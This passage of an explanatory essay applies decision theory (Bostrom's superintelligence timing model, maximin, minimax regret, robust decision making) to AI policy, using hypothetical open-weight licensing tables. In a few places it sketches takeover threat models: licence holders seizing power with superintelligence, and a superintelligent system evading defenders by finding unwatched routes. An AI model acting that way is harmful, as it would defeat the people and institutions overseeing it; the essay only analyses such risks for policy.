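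Later versions add three refinements. They discount future years by 3% annually, they make life after a successful launch twice as good as life now, and they assume that each extra year is worth less to somebody who already has many. With a launch risk that starts at 50%, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these best waiting times:

| Assumptions, each row adding one | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
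|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | Launch at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Future years discounted by 3% | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life after launch twice as good | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Extra years worth progressively less | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

The model's recommended delay hardly changes in the right-hand column, where safety research is productive. In the left-hand column, where research is slow, it goes from no delay to a generation's delay and back as the value placed on a life-year changes. That value is an ethical judgment on which reasonable people disagree.

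A further version splits the wait into the years before anyone can build such a system and a pause between building it and releasing it. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up sharply once researchers can study the real system, then slow down as the easiest improvements run out. A pause soon after the system is built would therefore improve safety more than an equally long one earlier. In many scenarios the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, the launch date should depend on the results.

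A pause in this model has a sign reversal of its own. It saves lives on average when the initial risk is high and safety research is productive, and it costs lives when the risk is already low. How a government carries out the pause matters too. Bostrom lists many ways in which one could backfire:

- It comes too early, seems pointless, and makes people unwilling to pause when it would help.
- Development moves to less scrupulous actors, or into military programmes with an exemption.
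- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so that AI leaps ahead when the pause ends.
- A temporary pause hardens into a permanent ban.

He finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive because it ends by itself when a competitor catches up, but current leads last only a few months. He concludes that the models don't support any particular policy on their own.

### How much depends on what superintelligence could deliver

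The 97% limit depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If a successful launch gives people *L* years instead of 40, launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk is below 1 − 40/*L*. That limit is 90% for *L* = 400, 33% for *L* = 60 (which Bostrom considers in case ageing remains untreated), and 11% for *L* = 45. An AI that levels off after modest medical advances would therefore justify much less risk.

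The limit can stay high even when a large *L* is unlikely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI can deliver 1,400 years and a 90% chance that it adds nothing, leaving *L* at 40. The average is 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years, and the limit is still 77%. The unlikely large payoff dominates the average, as it did when the payoffs in the open-weight table grew tenfold.

That calculation assumes that the launch is equally dangerous with or without a ceiling. If only a superintelligence could kill everyone, a launch that hit a ceiling would do neither good nor harm. The probability of a ceiling then cancels out, and the limit is again 97%. An analyst should therefore ask whether a ceiling would remove the danger along with the benefit before asking how likely it is.

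In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he had picked the figure of 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. He had seen opponents of AI claim the opposite. One commenter doubted that everybody would get the longer life, and argued that if only some 3,000 billionaires did, the world's average would barely rise above 40 years and almost no risk of annihilation would be worth taking.

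### Objections to the model, and Bostrom's replies

Most critics object to what the model leaves out. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that it ignores future generations, although Bostrom's earlier work helped found the view that they matter enormously. The model also replaces people's actual preferences with their well-being, and Häggström suspects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom's paper never mentions consent, and Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches.

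In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom has answered similar points from Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, and Oliver Habryka, who heads the organisation that runs the forum LessWrong. He thinks counting only existing people may be one part of a more plausible view, though he doesn't claim it is correct, and that a hard ethical problem may have to be analysed one part at a time. People care about their children, which favours a later launch, but also about their parents, which favours an earlier one. He answers the objection that a planner is deciding for the patient by saying that a patient can make the final decision and still want somebody to work out the odds.

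Habryka mainly objects that the ethical assumption decides the result in advance. If only the living count and only AI can let them live for centuries, it follows that they should gamble on AI. By the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answers that real governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. Habryka accepts that, but points out that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

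A commenter in the *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* discussion rebuilt the timing model to test how much this matters. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, people who care only about themselves should wait 8 months, and their life expectancy is 1,120 years. If they would give up a tenth of that for the sake of future generations, they can wait 11 years. Under the model's formula, waiting 11 years instead of 8 months cuts the launch risk from about 19% to about 6%. The case for hurrying therefore depends on giving future people almost no weight, which few people do.

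Another objection is to the use of expected value itself. Bostrom notes that the launch risk can also be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. A launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would then score the same as one with a 97% chance of killing everybody. A commenter argued that nearly everyone would find the first launch monstrous, and that the second is worse because it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild. Bostrom replied that the simple model was not meant to show that a 97% risk is "acceptable", only that launching raises life expectancy at risks up to that level. He added that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected number of deaths is the same.

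Häggström and Kulveit fear that readers will remember the surgery analogy and the 97% figure but forget the assumptions behind them. Häggström calls this a motte-and-bailey, in which an author suggests a bold conclusion and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The paper does state its restrictions near the start and repeat them at the end. But it doesn't apply them to its claim that surgery is the right analogy, even though a surgical patient risks only one life.

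### Whether such probabilities can guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor give no figure for *p* and think that nobody should base policy on one. They argue that a probability is well grounded if it rests on a record of similar events or on a precise model. An insurer can price car cover from past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the deck. AI risk has neither a useful record of similar events nor a precise model, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their estimates can differ by orders of magnitude.

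The probability of a given capability ceiling is hard to estimate from other technologies because their histories differ. Chess programs went far beyond the best humans, which suggests that AI might do the same elsewhere. But airliners have flown at about the same speed since the 1960s, which suggests that AI might level off. Whether AI is more like chess programs or airliners is the question in dispute, so choosing one of them as the reference class can't settle it.

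The usual reply is that a government has to choose, and its choice implies a probability even if it refuses to state one. A government that accepts the figures in the open-weight table is acting as though *p* were above 0.375 if it adopts RESTRICT, and below 0.10 if it adopts OPEN. Stating the number lets other people challenge it and work out what evidence would justify repealing the law. It also helps forecasters learn from their mistakes. Lifland and colleagues could see that their model had gone wrong because it had given a definite, low probability to what METR's estimate implied. If they had written only that a large speed-up was unlikely, they would have had much less to correct.

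This reply shows that numbers are useful for argument, not that they are accurate. Someone who can only say that *p* is between 0.05 and 0.6 has what philosophers call an imprecise credence, and each of the three policies is best somewhere in that range. Raising the stakes doesn't always make the choice easier either. With the tenfold payoffs, the best policy depends on whether *p* is 0.05 or 0.01, and no existing method can reliably distinguish the two.

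The claim about implicit probabilities also assumes that the government was maximising expected value. A government might choose RESILIENCE without taking any position on *p*, simply because it yields +10 in both worlds and the other two policies could do serious harm.

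## Choosing without probabilities: worst cases and regret

A government that cannot defend any figure for *p* can still compare the outcomes in its table, using two well-known rules from decision theory. **Maximin** picks the option whose worst outcome is best, and **minimax regret** picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Both rules are cautious, but they lead to different policies for open-weight models.

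### The best worst case

Maximin goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. As Manski recounts in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), Wald thought it a reasonable rule for someone who has no prior probabilities or doesn't know them. The worst outcomes in the open-weight table are −20 for RESTRICT, −80 for OPEN, 0 for doing nothing and +10 for RESILIENCE, so maximin picks RESILIENCE.

The rule uses only those four numbers. If RESTRICT gained 6,000 in the unbounded world instead of 60, the rule would still favor RESILIENCE because RESTRICT might lose 20 units. Leonard Savage, another founder of decision theory, called the rule "ultrapessimistic" in 1951 and complained that in some cases no amount of evidence could change its result. The open-weight rule is such a case, because RESTRICT's worst outcome would still be −20 even if new research convinced everybody that the unbounded world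 was 99% likely. Only evidence that ruled out the bounded world would change the choice.

Maximin has the advantage that an official only has to rank the outcomes from best to worst, without judging how far apart they are.

### The largest regret

Savage's alternative was to measure **regret**, the gap between what an option yields in a world and what the best option would have yielded there. OPEN is the best option in the bounded world, at +20, and RESTRICT is the best in the unbounded world, at +60. Subtracting each option's value from those figures gives the regrets:

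| Option | Regret in the bounded world | Regret in the unbounded world | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESTRICT | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| OPEN | 0 | 140 | 140 |
| RESILIENCE | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Do nothing | 20 | 60 | 60 |

Minimax regret picks RESTRICT.

Maximin and minimax regret disagree because only minimax regret counts a missed gain. A government that chooses RESILIENCE is sure to do some good, but if the world turns out to be unbounded, it gives up the 50 extra units a licence would have brought. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, explains that maximin ranks policies by their worst outcome in absolute terms, while minimax regret ranks them by their worst shortfall from what was achievable. The rules are sure to agree only in special cases, such as when the best achievable outcome is the same in every world.

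The maximin choice also depends on the baseline, as the repeal example showed. If doing nothing left society at 100 in the bounded world and 0 in the unbounded one, RESTRICT would leave it at 80 and 60 respectively, and RESILIENCE at 110 and 10. The maximin choice would then switch to RESTRICT. The regrets would stay the same, because adding the same amount to every figure in a column doesn't change the differences between them. For the same reason, a government that already has the licence would calculate the same regrets as one that doesn't.

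Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, see a good reason to prefer minimax regret to the worst-case rule. If one scenario is a disaster whatever the planners do, the worst-case rule chooses the option that is least bad in that scenario, even if it is only slightly better there and another option is much better in every other scenario. They also compared the rules on problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing each cost at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under the worst-case rule and 0.329 under minimax regret. Choosing without looking at the costs would give an average of 0.5, so using either rule made much more difference than the choice between them.

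### Mixing two policies

Regret also gives a reason to mix policies. In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, Manski (2009) imagines a fatal disease, x-pox, with two proposed treatments. One works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. If a health agency gives everyone the same treatment, either everyone lives or everyone dies. If it gives each treatment to half the population, half are certain to survive. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either course, but minimax regret favours the split, because it halves the largest number of deaths that a different choice could have prevented.

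Now suppose that the government can combine RESTRICT and RESILIENCE, and that each policy's effects are proportional to its share. If *f* is RESTRICT's share, the mix yields 10 − 30*f* in the bounded world and 10 + 50*f* in the unbounded one. The regrets are

bounded world: 20 − (10 − 30*f*) = 10 + 30*f*

unbounded world: 60 − (10 + 50*f*) = 50 − 50*f*

Increasing the share for RESTRICT raises the first regret and lowers the second. The larger of the two is smallest when both equal 25, at *f* = 0.5. An even split between RESTRICT and RESILIENCE therefore has a much smaller maximum regret than either policy alone. It yields −5 in the bounded world and +35 in the unbounded one.

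Maximin rules out this mix because its worst outcome is a loss. Someone who maximises expected value would have no reason to prefer it either. At *p* = 0.375 the mix has the same expected value as RESTRICT or RESILIENCE alone, and at any other credence one of the two is better.

The assumption of proportional effects is doubtful for open-weight models. Manski warns that mixing may not work when one person's treatment affects everyone else, as with carbon emissions, which change the whole planet's climate wherever they occur. Similarly, if only half of developers need a licence, the other half can still publish a dangerous model for everyone to download. Half of RESTRICT might then keep half its drawbacks without providing any of its benefit. The mix would yield −5 in the unbounded world instead of +35. Its regret would be 65, which is worse than choosing either policy outright. A licence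 for only the most capable models could do better, but that is a new option and needs its own figures.

Mixing can also seem unfair, because two developers with equally capable models would face different rules. Manski answers that everyone can have the same chance of each treatment before the assignment is made, and that societies already accept random tax audits and jury service on those terms.

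When a decision repeats, a mix also works as an experiment. In Manski's example, a school district knows that its pupils complete an average of 2.7 out of four years of high school, but knows nothing about how they would do after a new summer programme. Minimax regret assigns the programme to (4 − 2.7) / 4 = 32.5% of pupils in the first year. As good results come in, the share rises to 40%, 50%, 70% and finally 100%. A government can also learn from a bad release of model weights, but it cannot take the weights back the way a school can drop a failed programme.

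### How an option nobody chooses can change the winner

The main flaw of minimax regret is that its verdict depends on which other options are on the menu. Suppose someone proposes a heavy subsidy for open release, worth +50 in the bounded world and −200 in the unbounded one. The best achievable result in the bounded world rises from 20 to 50, so every other option's regret there rises by 30:

| Option | Regret in the bounded world | Regret in the unbounded world | Largest regret |
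|---|---|---|---|
| RESTRICT | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| OPEN | 30 | 140 | 140 |
| RESILIENCE | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Do nothing | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Heavy subsidy | 0 | 260 | 260 |

The subsidy has by far the largest regret, so the rule never selects it. But adding it to the options makes the rule select RESILIENCE instead of RESTRICT, even though neither policy's effects have changed. Expected value avoids this problem because adding the subsidy can't change how RESTRICT compares with RESILIENCE, although the subsidy might itself have the highest expected value if *p* is low.

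The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954 and considered it very serious. Anderson and Zachary have since shown that adding a suitable decoy can make any option win if it is strictly the best in at least one scenario. OPEN, for example, seems a poor choice because its largest regret is 140. But if the heavy subsidy is replaced with a scheme worth +160 in the bounded world and −100 in the unbounded one, RESILIENCE's largest regret rises to 150 and RESTRICT's to 180. The scheme's own largest regret is 160, so OPEN wins because its largest regret is still 140.

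This matters whenever interested parties help to propose the options. Anderson and Zachary describe how Britain's National Grid has used the rule, under the name "least worst regret", to choose each year which network reinforcements to start. They warn that a planner choosing among projects from several firms may be open to manipulation. An AI company that wanted to defeat a licence could likewise propose an extravagant subsidy it had no hope of getting.

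A decoy has an effect only if it beats every existing option in at least one world. Officials can also require every option to be one the government could adopt, with some evidence for its promised benefits. But Anderson and Zachary prove that, with three or more options, any rule based continuously on regrets either depends on the menu or is equivalent to maximising expected value with some set of probabilities.

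Defenders of minimax regret reply that letting a choice depend on the menu isn't irrational in itself. Manski points out that Chernoff's only argument was his own feeling that an undesirable option should have no influence. The economist Amartya Sen argued that one can't judge such a principle without considering the context of the decision. Manski judges a violation of the principle by whether it leads to worse outcomes, and it never forces anyone to choose a *dominated* option, one that is no better than some alternative in any world and is worse in at least one.

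That reply is correct, but it doesn't help the official in the example, because neither RESTRICT nor RESILIENCE dominates the other, so both pass Manski's test. If the +50 is a serious estimate, the subsidy arguably shows how much good open models could do if AI stays bounded, and the official should worry more about missing that good. But this argument doesn't stop a lobbyist from inventing the number.

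The choice of policy also depends on which worlds the analyst lists. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, notes that decision theory deals only with "known unknowns", the possibilities that somebody has thought to list. Suppose an analyst adds a third world, in which the few licence holders use superintelligence to seize power. RESTRICT yields −100 there, and RESILIENCE, still worth 10, is the best option. RESTRICT's largest regret rises from 40 to 110, so RESILIENCE now has the smallest maximum regret, at 50. This result is the same whether the analyst thinks the third world has a one in three chance or one in a million. Deciding which possibilities are too far-fetched to include therefore still requires a judgement about probability.

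### Precaution in AI law

Legal scholars mostly discuss maximin, often as a basis for the precautionary principle. Under that principle, governments should act against extreme threats even when nobody can say how likely they are. Economists call this absence of known probabilities Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921.

In the *Lawfare* article *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, law professor Tokson (2024) applies maximin to AI. He is responding to Narayanan and Kapoor, who argued on their blog that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Tokson accepts that the risk is hard to quantify, but argues that if a technology carries a more than trivial risk of catastrophe, policymakers should choose the approach with the best worst case. Since many AI experts warn of such a risk, he prefers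 regulating now to waiting for better estimates. He supported California's SB 1047, a bill that would have set basic safety requirements for developers of the most capable models.

Tokson's argument assumes that regulation has the better worst case, which isn't true in the open-weight table, because RESTRICT can do harm and doing nothing scores 0 by definition. His conclusion follows if the figures include how bad the unbounded world would be anyway, as in the example where society stood at 60 with the licence and at 0 without it. His argument also depends on probability, because the risk has to be "nontrivial". He suggests estimating it by multiplying the chances that AI becomes superintelligent, that its goals conflict with human ones, and that humanity then dies out.

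The philosopher John Rawls, who made maximin famous, thought it suitable only when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above what the safe option guarantees, and faces intolerable outcomes under the other options. Critics of *p* would say that the open-weight decision meets the first condition. It fails the second, since a government that picks RESILIENCE over RESTRICT may give up 50 units. It meets the third only in part, because a loss of 80 under OPEN might be intolerable but a loss of 20 under RESTRICT hardly is. Rawls's conditions therefore give a better reason to avoid OPEN than to avoid RESTRICT.

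Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, a paper for the Institute for Law & AI, rejects maximin for American government agencies. Under maximin, a regulator would refuse a drug that will probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of a serious long-term defect that the trials missed, because in the worst case it harms millions of people. Supporters can answer that the drug's probability of harm is known, and that they would use maximin only where nobody knows the probability. Phillips-Robins anticipates this and denies that such cases exist in practical policymaking, because every choice implies some probability.

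He would have agencies start with an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, including rough probabilities. But he doesn't trust the numbers completely when a tiny chance of an enormous loss decides the result. In those cases he would also want the agency to make a convincing case in words.

### When acting and not acting could both end in catastrophe

Phillips-Robins's second objection is that maximin often gives no guidance. No policy can rule out a terrible pandemic, and if the worst case is the same under every option, the rule can't rank them. He also cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's point that acting and not acting may both lead to catastrophe. Research on new pathogens might prevent the next pandemic or cause it, and AI might cure the worst diseases or destroy humanity.

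The open-weight decision can have the same structure. Suppose a superintelligence could cause a catastrophe worth −1,000, in one world because anyone can download the system and in the other because the licence holders seize power. The figures below are total outcomes, not differences from doing nothing.

| Option | Bounded world | Unbounded world, danger from open release | Unbounded world, danger from licence holders | Worst outcome |
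|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESTRICT | −20 | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Do nothing | 0 | −1,000 | 0 | −1,000 |
| RESILIENCE | +10 | −900 | +10 | −900 |

RESTRICT and doing nothing tie under maximin. They also tie under minimax regret, because with only those two options each has a largest regret of 1,000. If somebody revised the value of one catastrophe to −1,001, an official following either rule would choose the option that avoids it, because of a difference that nobody could measure. Neither rule's result would change if one catastrophe were a thousand times more likely than the other, although that is surely what the official would most want to know.

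Both rules choose RESILIENCE when it is available. It doesn't prevent the catastrophe from open release, but it makes the catastrophe slightly less severe. Maximin can therefore still rank policies that all carry a risk of disaster, but only by how bad the disaster would be. A licence that cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 1% would rank no higher under maximin, since the worst case would still be possible.

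### Regret in climate policy, and its absence from AI strategy

Climate economists have faced a similar problem for longer. In Clarke's *Climate policy decisions under uncertainty* (2015), a government can cut emissions at a cost of *C* to avoid a loss of *L*. There are three possibilities, with these costs:

| Option | Cuts prevent the loss | No serious climate change | Cuts fail |
|---|---|---|---|
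| Cut emissions | *C* | *C* | *C* + *L* |
| Don't cut | *L* | 0 | *L* |

The worst case is paying for emissions cuts and suffering the loss anyway. A worst-case rule therefore favors not cutting emissions if there is any chance that the cuts will fail. This is odd, because people associate the rule with precaution.

Minimax regret gives a more sensible answer. A government that cuts emissions can regret at most the wasted cost, *C*. One that doesn't can regret at most *L* − *C*, the loss it could have avoided minus the money it saved. The rule therefore favours cutting emissions whenever *L* is more than twice *C*.

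The same test works for a simple choice between RESTRICT and doing nothing. The licence costs 20 and has a net gain of 60 in the unbounded world, so it prevents a loss of 80 there. That is more than twice the cost, so the government should adopt it. This holds even if the licence might fail completely, because the largest regret from adopting it would still be the wasted 20. But the official who expected a leaky licence and wrote +10 assumes it would prevent a loss of only 30 even in the unbounded world, which is less than twice the cost.

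Researchers now apply the rule to much larger problems. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) finds the best schedule of emission cuts for each of many possible states of the world, calculates the regret of every schedule in every state, and selects the schedule whose largest regret is smallest. This avoids having to decide which climate model is right.

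A search of research papers since mid-2024 found no AI strategy document that computes regret. The closest match was *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which sets out both rules but concerns prediction and the choice of treatments, not AI policy. One likely reason for the lack of regret calculations is that AI has no equivalent of the models climate economists use to estimate the damage under a given policy. Sullivan and Feldman, for example, describe in which of their eight worlds export controls would help or harm, but they don't estimate by how much, which a regret calculation requires.

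## Looking for options and portfolios that hold up in both worlds

RESILIENCE yields 10 in both worlds, so it is a **robust option**, one that does acceptably in every world considered. Robust options are most useful under **deep uncertainty**, when people cannot agree on the probabilities, the model or the value of outcomes, because people who disagree about these may still agree on what to do.

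Real policies rarely perform equally well in both worlds, so analysts usually have to build a robust option by taking an ordinary plan, finding the futures in which it fails, and amending it.

### Testing a plan against many futures

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed a method for this called **robust decision making**. Analysts traditionally agree on a forecast and then look for the plan that suits it best. As Popper (2022) explains in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, robust decision making works the other way round. The analysts begin with a plan and look for the assumptions under which it would fail, so the people involved can agree on a decision without agreeing on a forecast. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe a cycle of four steps:

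1. The people involved set out their goals, their options and what they don't know.
2. Analysts run a computer model of the plan hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate the failures from the successes.
4. Everyone compares the plan with amended versions, weighs the trade-offs, and repeats the cycle until they settle on one.

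One of their examples is a water agency in southern California that wrote a 25-year plan in 2005 without considering climate change. RAND ran the plan through 200 cases. The agency counted a case as a failure if the total cost, including shortages, was at least 20% above its best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 cases. Of the six unknowns, only a combination of three caused the high costs: at least 10% less rain, at least 3% less rain soaking into the region's aquifers, and larger effects of climate change on imported water than anyone expected.

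Reviewing the same plan every five years, and correcting it if the gap between supply and demand had grown too large, cut the failures to about 30. The agency chose a version with regular reviews, more recycling and more storage of surplus water, which cut the failures to 25. Adding every listed improvement would have removed nearly all the failures, but that plan would have been the hardest to carry out.

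Running many cases can also expose an assumption that decides the answer. In 2007, Congress was considering whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, which it later did. Two government bodies estimated the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, because they assumed a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. Lempert and colleagues varied that assumption along with 16 others and found that the guarantee saved taxpayers money at almost any other level of compensation.

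### A small test of the open-weight rule

The open-weight decision is simple enough to test by hand. The test uses two unknowns from earlier sections, the position *x* at which capability levels off and whether the licence binds foreign developers. At the top of the scale, RESTRICT is worth 60 if the licence binds them and only 10 if it doesn't. Five positions and two possibilities for the licence make ten futures.

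| Option | *x* = 0.1 | *x* = 0.3 | *x* = 0.5 | *x* = 0.7 | *x* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESTRICT, if the licence binds everyone | −12 | +4 | +20 | +36 | +52 |
| RESTRICT, if the licence leaks | −17 | −11 | −5 | +1 | +7 |
| OPEN, in either case | +10 | −10 | −30 | −50 | −70 |
| RESILIENCE, in either case | +10 | +10 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

If any loss counts as a failure, OPEN fails in eight futures, RESTRICT in four and RESILIENCE in none. RESTRICT does harm when capability levels off early, and with a leaky licence it does harm even when capability gets halfway up the scale.

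The government can fix the leak by writing the law so that the licence starts only once an international agreement binds the main foreign developers. In the five leaky futures the licence then never starts and yields 0, so the amended law fails in only one future out of ten. The government loses the small gains, 1 and 7, that a leaky licence would have brought at *x* = 0.7 and *x* = 0.9.

### When "good enough" is a good rule

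**Robust satisficing** is the decision rule of choosing the plan that fails in the fewest futures. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, describe it as asking what outcome would be good enough, then choosing the option that achieves it in the widest set of circumstances. The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, ask whether this is a rational way to choose.

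They think it appeals mainly because a policy chosen to suit a best guess may be terrible under other probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out. For example, an official whose best guess is *p* = 0.08 would choose OPEN, which has an expected value of 12, over RESILIENCE, which has 10. But if the evidence also allows *p* = 0.4, choosing OPEN risks an expected value of −20 for a gain of two units.

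A weakness of the rule is that its result depends on which futures the analyst tests. RESTRICT failed in four of the ten futures above. If the analyst had tested *x* at 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 and 0.9 instead, it would have failed in eight, with no change in AI or the licence. Saying that a plan works in "most" futures gives each tested future equal weight. That looks very much like giving each an equal probability, even though people use robust satisficing because they distrust such probabilities.

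Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a defence for analysts who count probability estimates instead of futures. If the evidence is too thin for any single estimate of *p* to be the correct one, the share of estimates that favours a plan isn't a probability. The two are unsure how many people this will persuade, and it doesn't help analysts who count futures, because exactly one future will happen.

They also ask why anyone should settle for "good enough". Taken literally, the rule lets a government pick a plan that is worse than another in every future, if both pass the test. They propose requiring every plan to pass and discarding any plan that another one dominates.

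Their more original defence comes from voting theory and treats each plausible probability estimate as a voter. If every voter names only a favourite, similar options split the vote. In their example, 60% of voters prefer a climate policy that combines a carbon tax with subsidies, and 40% prefer a tax alone. When two versions of the combined policy are on the ballot, each gets 30% and the tax wins. *Approval voting* avoids this by letting people vote for every option they find acceptable. Robust satisficing is a form of approval voting in which the probability estimates are the voters.

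The same approach works for the open-weight decision. Suppose ten voters have *p* = 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, and each judges the options by expected value.

| Option | Voters who rank it first | Voters who approve, if 5 is good enough | Voters who approve, if 15 is good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESTRICT | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| OPEN | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| RESILIENCE | 3 | 10 | 0 |

RESTRICT wins on first choices. But if parliament were considering three nearly identical licensing bills, they might split the vote and get two each, and RESILIENCE would win with three. Approval voting prevents this vote splitting. With a threshold of 5, RESILIENCE wins however many licensing bills there are.

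But with a threshold of 15, RESTRICT wins and RESILIENCE gets no votes. The result therefore depends on the threshold, and people who disagree about AI will also disagree about where to set it. Someone who fears that a superintelligence could end civilisation won't think a modest improvement in cyber defences is good enough.

Mogensen and Thorstad argue that the threshold should be a fixed level, though they don't say where it should be. RAND's analysts usually define success by regret instead, so a plan passes if its result is close enough to the best achievable one. Adding an option can then change which plans pass, which is the same flaw that let a decoy change the result of minimax regret. A fixed level also suits catastrophes better, since a ruined planet is a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it. Mogensen and Thorstad's conclusion is tentative, because some other voting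 method might be better than approval voting.

### How far AI policy has used these methods

Nobody seems to have published a full robust-decision-making study of an AI policy. In 2022, Popper knew of no complete example in American national security. *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends the methods to AI governance researchers. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, presents them as tools for climate policy.

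RAND has used other methods to study artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can. Girven describes 52 runs of crisis exercises, based on nine scenarios, in which policymakers and technologists spent more than 1,400 player-hours deciding how to respond. Such exercises can show where a plan fails, but 52 runs with people cover far fewer assumptions than thousands of computer runs. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to model the race between the United States and China.

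*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) comes closest to a robustness test. This RAND report, which language models mostly drafted under the direction of human researchers, separates policies that are worth having whenever AGI arrives from those that depend on the date. The first group includes technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking trends and forums for international coordination. The second includes strict near-term safety requirements, which make sense only if AGI is close, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs, which makes sense only if it is distant.

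The sorting rests on argument rather than simulation, and short timelines are a large exception to it. Some leaders of AI companies expect human-level AI by 2029 at the latest, and Sarma and colleagues accept that many of their preparations might not be ready by then. A programme that takes ten years to build isn't robust if human-level AI arrives in three, so they recommend starting at once and giving priority to whatever a government can do quickly.

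A full study would face the same obstacle as a regret calculation, the lack of a model that links AI policies to their effects.

### Policies meant to help whatever AI becomes

People in Washington often call such measures "no-regrets" policies. At a January 2026 meeting on the risks of AGI, two members of Congress and a group of experts discussed which no-regrets actions the government could take (Federation of American Scientists, 2026).

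Narayanan and Kapoor use almost the same phrase in their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They divide resilience policies into four groups:

| Group | Examples | When it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society in general | Protecting the free press and fair labour markets | Whatever happens with AI |
| Laying the groundwork for defence and policy | Research on risks, transparency rules for developers, technical expertise in government, international cooperation | Whatever happens with AI |
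| Direct protection | Early warning systems, defences against known risks, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers | Whatever happens with AI |
| Spreading AI and its oversight | Competition, open model releases, wide access to AI for defenders, several regulators instead of one | If AI is a normal technology, though it might make a superintelligence harder to control |

A "no regret" policy here is one that does some good in every future, though it may have nonzero regret in the technical sense. RESILIENCE, for example, does good in both worlds, but its regret is 10 in one and 50 in the other.

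OPEN belongs to the last group. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments also spread AI cautiously, while preparing to change course if it develops differently than expected. Changing course is hard once weights are public.

The distinction between the two groups is also less clear than it looks. Encouraging defenders to adopt AI is classed as a measure that helps in any future, but it may differ only in scale from making AI widely available for defence, which is classed as one that could backfire. Some critics go further and doubt that any policy is robust once all its indirect effects are counted.

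### Whether resilience would work against a superintelligence

In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan defend resilience in response to the journalist Derek Thompson. He had argued that AI's dangers emerge without warning, even to its developers, and that this justifies extraordinary measures such as stopping companies from releasing products. Kapoor and Narayanan repeat their warning that a society relying on restrictions is brittle. If restrictions delay a capability's spread by only a few months, they add, the urgent task is to prepare for when everyone has it.

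Their best evidence comes from computer security. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds brought down leading websites. Society responded with better browsers and operating systems, faster repairs and rewards for reporting flaws, without restricting access to computers. Later, automated tools became far better than unaided humans at finding flaws, and anybody could download them. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because they had deeper access to their own systems. Defenses are also possible in biology, because an attacker still has to obtain materials and equipment. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous substances no matter where the attacker got the instructions.

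Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change won't be smooth, that hospitals, schools and power grids are poorly defended, and that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run. They also explain why governments neglect resilience. Building it takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, which the American federal government handles badly. A restriction requires only an order from the executive and mainly burdens AI companies, which many people find satisfying.

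All of these examples involve human attackers, or software that humans wrote and directed. Each defence relies on a step that the attacker cannot avoid and that the defenders know about. A system far more capable than any human might find a route that nobody was watching, or exploit weaknesses faster than institutions could repair them. Defenders could use equally capable AI, but then their safety would depend on controlling that AI, which is the original problem. The history of computer worms therefore offers little reassurance to anyone who accepts that such a system could exist. Narayanan and Kapoor reject that premise because they think superintelligence, as people usually imagine it, is an incoherent idea.

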